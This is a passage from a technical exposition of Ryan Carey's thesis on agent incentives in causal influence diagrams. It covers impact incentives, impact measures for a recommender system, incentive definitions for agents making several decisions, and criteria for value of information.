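(As printed in the thesis, the definition applies only to variables that are *not* descendants of the decision. This must be a slip, since the criterion would then rule out every impact incentive.)

The proof is short:

- If X is not a descendant of the decision, no policy can change it.
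- If no utility node is a descendant of the decision, every policy is optimal. This includes the baseline, under which X is at its baseline value.
- If both are descendants, let X and the utility each copy the decision along a path. Then D = 1 is the only optimal choice, and it changes X from the value it has under a baseline of D = 0.

This criterion rules out much less than the criterion for instrumental control incentives, because the paths to X and to the utility can be separate. If the agent can affect its utility at all, the criterion rules out only variables that the decision cannot affect.

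Every graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on X also admits an impact incentive on X. An individual model can still have the first without the second, although Carey writes that impact incentives apply to all variables with an instrumental control incentive. For example, Ann, who texts Ben the name of the café she has chosen, has an instrumental control incentive on where he goes. But she has no impact incentive on where he goes, because all her policies are optimal, so whichever one we choose as the baseline is an optimal policy with no impact relative to that baseline.

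Impact incentives are less sensitive than instrumental control incentives to what the analyst takes as the agent's utility. Carey's example is a Q-learner, which raises the same difficulty as the actor-critic system. The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world if the analyst takes the actual reward as the learner's utility, but not if the analyst uses the learner's own estimate of the reward. Both graphs admit an impact incentive on the next state.

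Designers can limit side effects by adding an *impact measure*, a penalty for changing a sensitive variable. Suppose the recommender loses λ clicks for every user whose opinion differs from what it would have been after neutral posts. Polarising posts then score 6 − 0.5λ on average and neutral posts still score 5, so the recommender switches to neutral posts when λ exceeds 2. But the penalty also creates the path posts → opinion → penalty, which gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive on opinion. As Carey notes, the agent will now try to control the variable to keep it near its baseline.

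The choice between a path-specific objective and an impact measure depends on the designers' purpose. A path-specific objective, such as the redesigned recommender's, gives the agent no reason to influence opinion and leaves users free to develop new interests. An impact measure suits designers who want opinion to stay near a chosen baseline, whatever might cause it to change. Carey gives the example of a recommender that suppresses extremist content because its designers want it to protect users from political content creators.

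The penalty depends on what each user's opinion would have been after other posts, which nobody can observe. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead, which an experiment with two groups of users can measure. This avoids the counterfactual but can miss changes that offset one another. If a policy polarised a tenth of users and calmed another tenth, the two groups would have the same distribution of opinions, although a fifth of the users had changed.

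### Several decisions

When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentives at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. Suppose a driver writes a note in the morning naming one of two roads, then reads it in the afternoon and picks a road. The valley road takes 30 minutes and the hill road takes 50. If her afternoon rule is to follow the note, she has an incentive to control which road it names, because naming the hill road would add 20 minutes to her drive. If her rule is always to take the valley road, the note makes no difference. She can arrive in 30 minutes with either rule.

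Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that fixing the policies at all decisions but one turns a problem with several decisions into a single-decision problem. Carey's thesis uses this to define the incentives at a decision Dᵢ, by fixing a policy for every other decision and applying the single-decision definition to the resulting model. Because the result can depend on the policies chosen, Carey defines four versions of the incentive.

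His example is a lock with two dials, which opens only if both are set to 9. If the first dial is at 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second. If the first dial is at 8, nothing the agent does with the second will open the lock, so it has no such incentive. Every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9.

| The incentive is present when the other decisions follow … | Position of the second dial | The driver's note |
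|---|---|---|
| every policy | No | No |
| every optimal policy | Yes | No |
| at least one optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| at least one policy | Yes | Yes |

Each version implies the ones below it in the table. Carey proves that the path criterion is sound for all four. The analyst replaces every decision except Dᵢ with a chance node and looks for a directed path from Dᵢ through X to a utility node. If no such path exists, no compatible model has the incentive on X at Dᵢ in any version. The single-decision theorem applies here because a fixed rule for another decision is a function from that node's parents to its value, like the function at any chance node.

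Several decisions also bring back the incentive to obtain better information. In the earlier model of the fitness tracker, the step count reveals physical activity if the firmware works and is always 0 if it is broken. With one decision, the criterion ruled out an instrumental control incentive on the firmware. Now suppose that the system first decides whether to repair the firmware. There is then a path

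repair → firmware → step count → recommendation → fitness.

Every optimal policy repairs the firmware and follows the step count, which gives a utility of 1. If the firmware were as it would have been without the repair, the expected utility would fall to 0. Under every optimal policy, the system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the firmware at its first decision.

Carey does not claim that the criterion is complete for several decisions. Whether it is complete depends on the version of the definition. For "at least one optimal policy", the copying construction still works. Let Dᵢ be 1, and let every later variable on the path, including any other decision, copy the one before it. Total utility is then 1 and cannot be higher, so this policy is optimal. With the other decisions fixed in this way, only Dᵢ = 1 is optimal, and setting X as if Dᵢ were 0 reduces utility to 0.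 The same model covers the weaker version, "at least one policy".

For "every optimal policy", the driver is a counterexample. Her graph is

choice of words → note → road → travel time.

In every compatible model, travel time depends only on the road and noise, so one optimal policy ignores the note and takes the road with the best expected time. Under that policy, she has no incentive to control the note. The graph has the required path, but no compatible model has the incentive under every optimal policy, so the criterion is not complete for this version. The result that almost every model has the incentive also fails here, because it relied on X never being upstream of a decision that could ignore it.

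Deleting the arrows from useless observations first, as the 2019 criterion does, could rule out the driver's note, but useless observations are harder to find when there are several decisions. In 2022, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt gave the first complete graphical criterion for value of information in problems with several decisions, in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. It applies to soluble problems, where, roughly, the agent can find its best rule for each decision without knowing the rules it used for earlier ones. Two friends who have to meet without communicating face an insoluble problem, because neither can tell which café is best without knowing how the other will choose.

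For insoluble problems, Carey's thesis shows that in many graphs where the strongest existing test cannot prove an observation useless, some model makes it useful. The thesis does not settle the question for every graph, so a control criterion that relied on deleting useless observations could still give false alarms in these problems.
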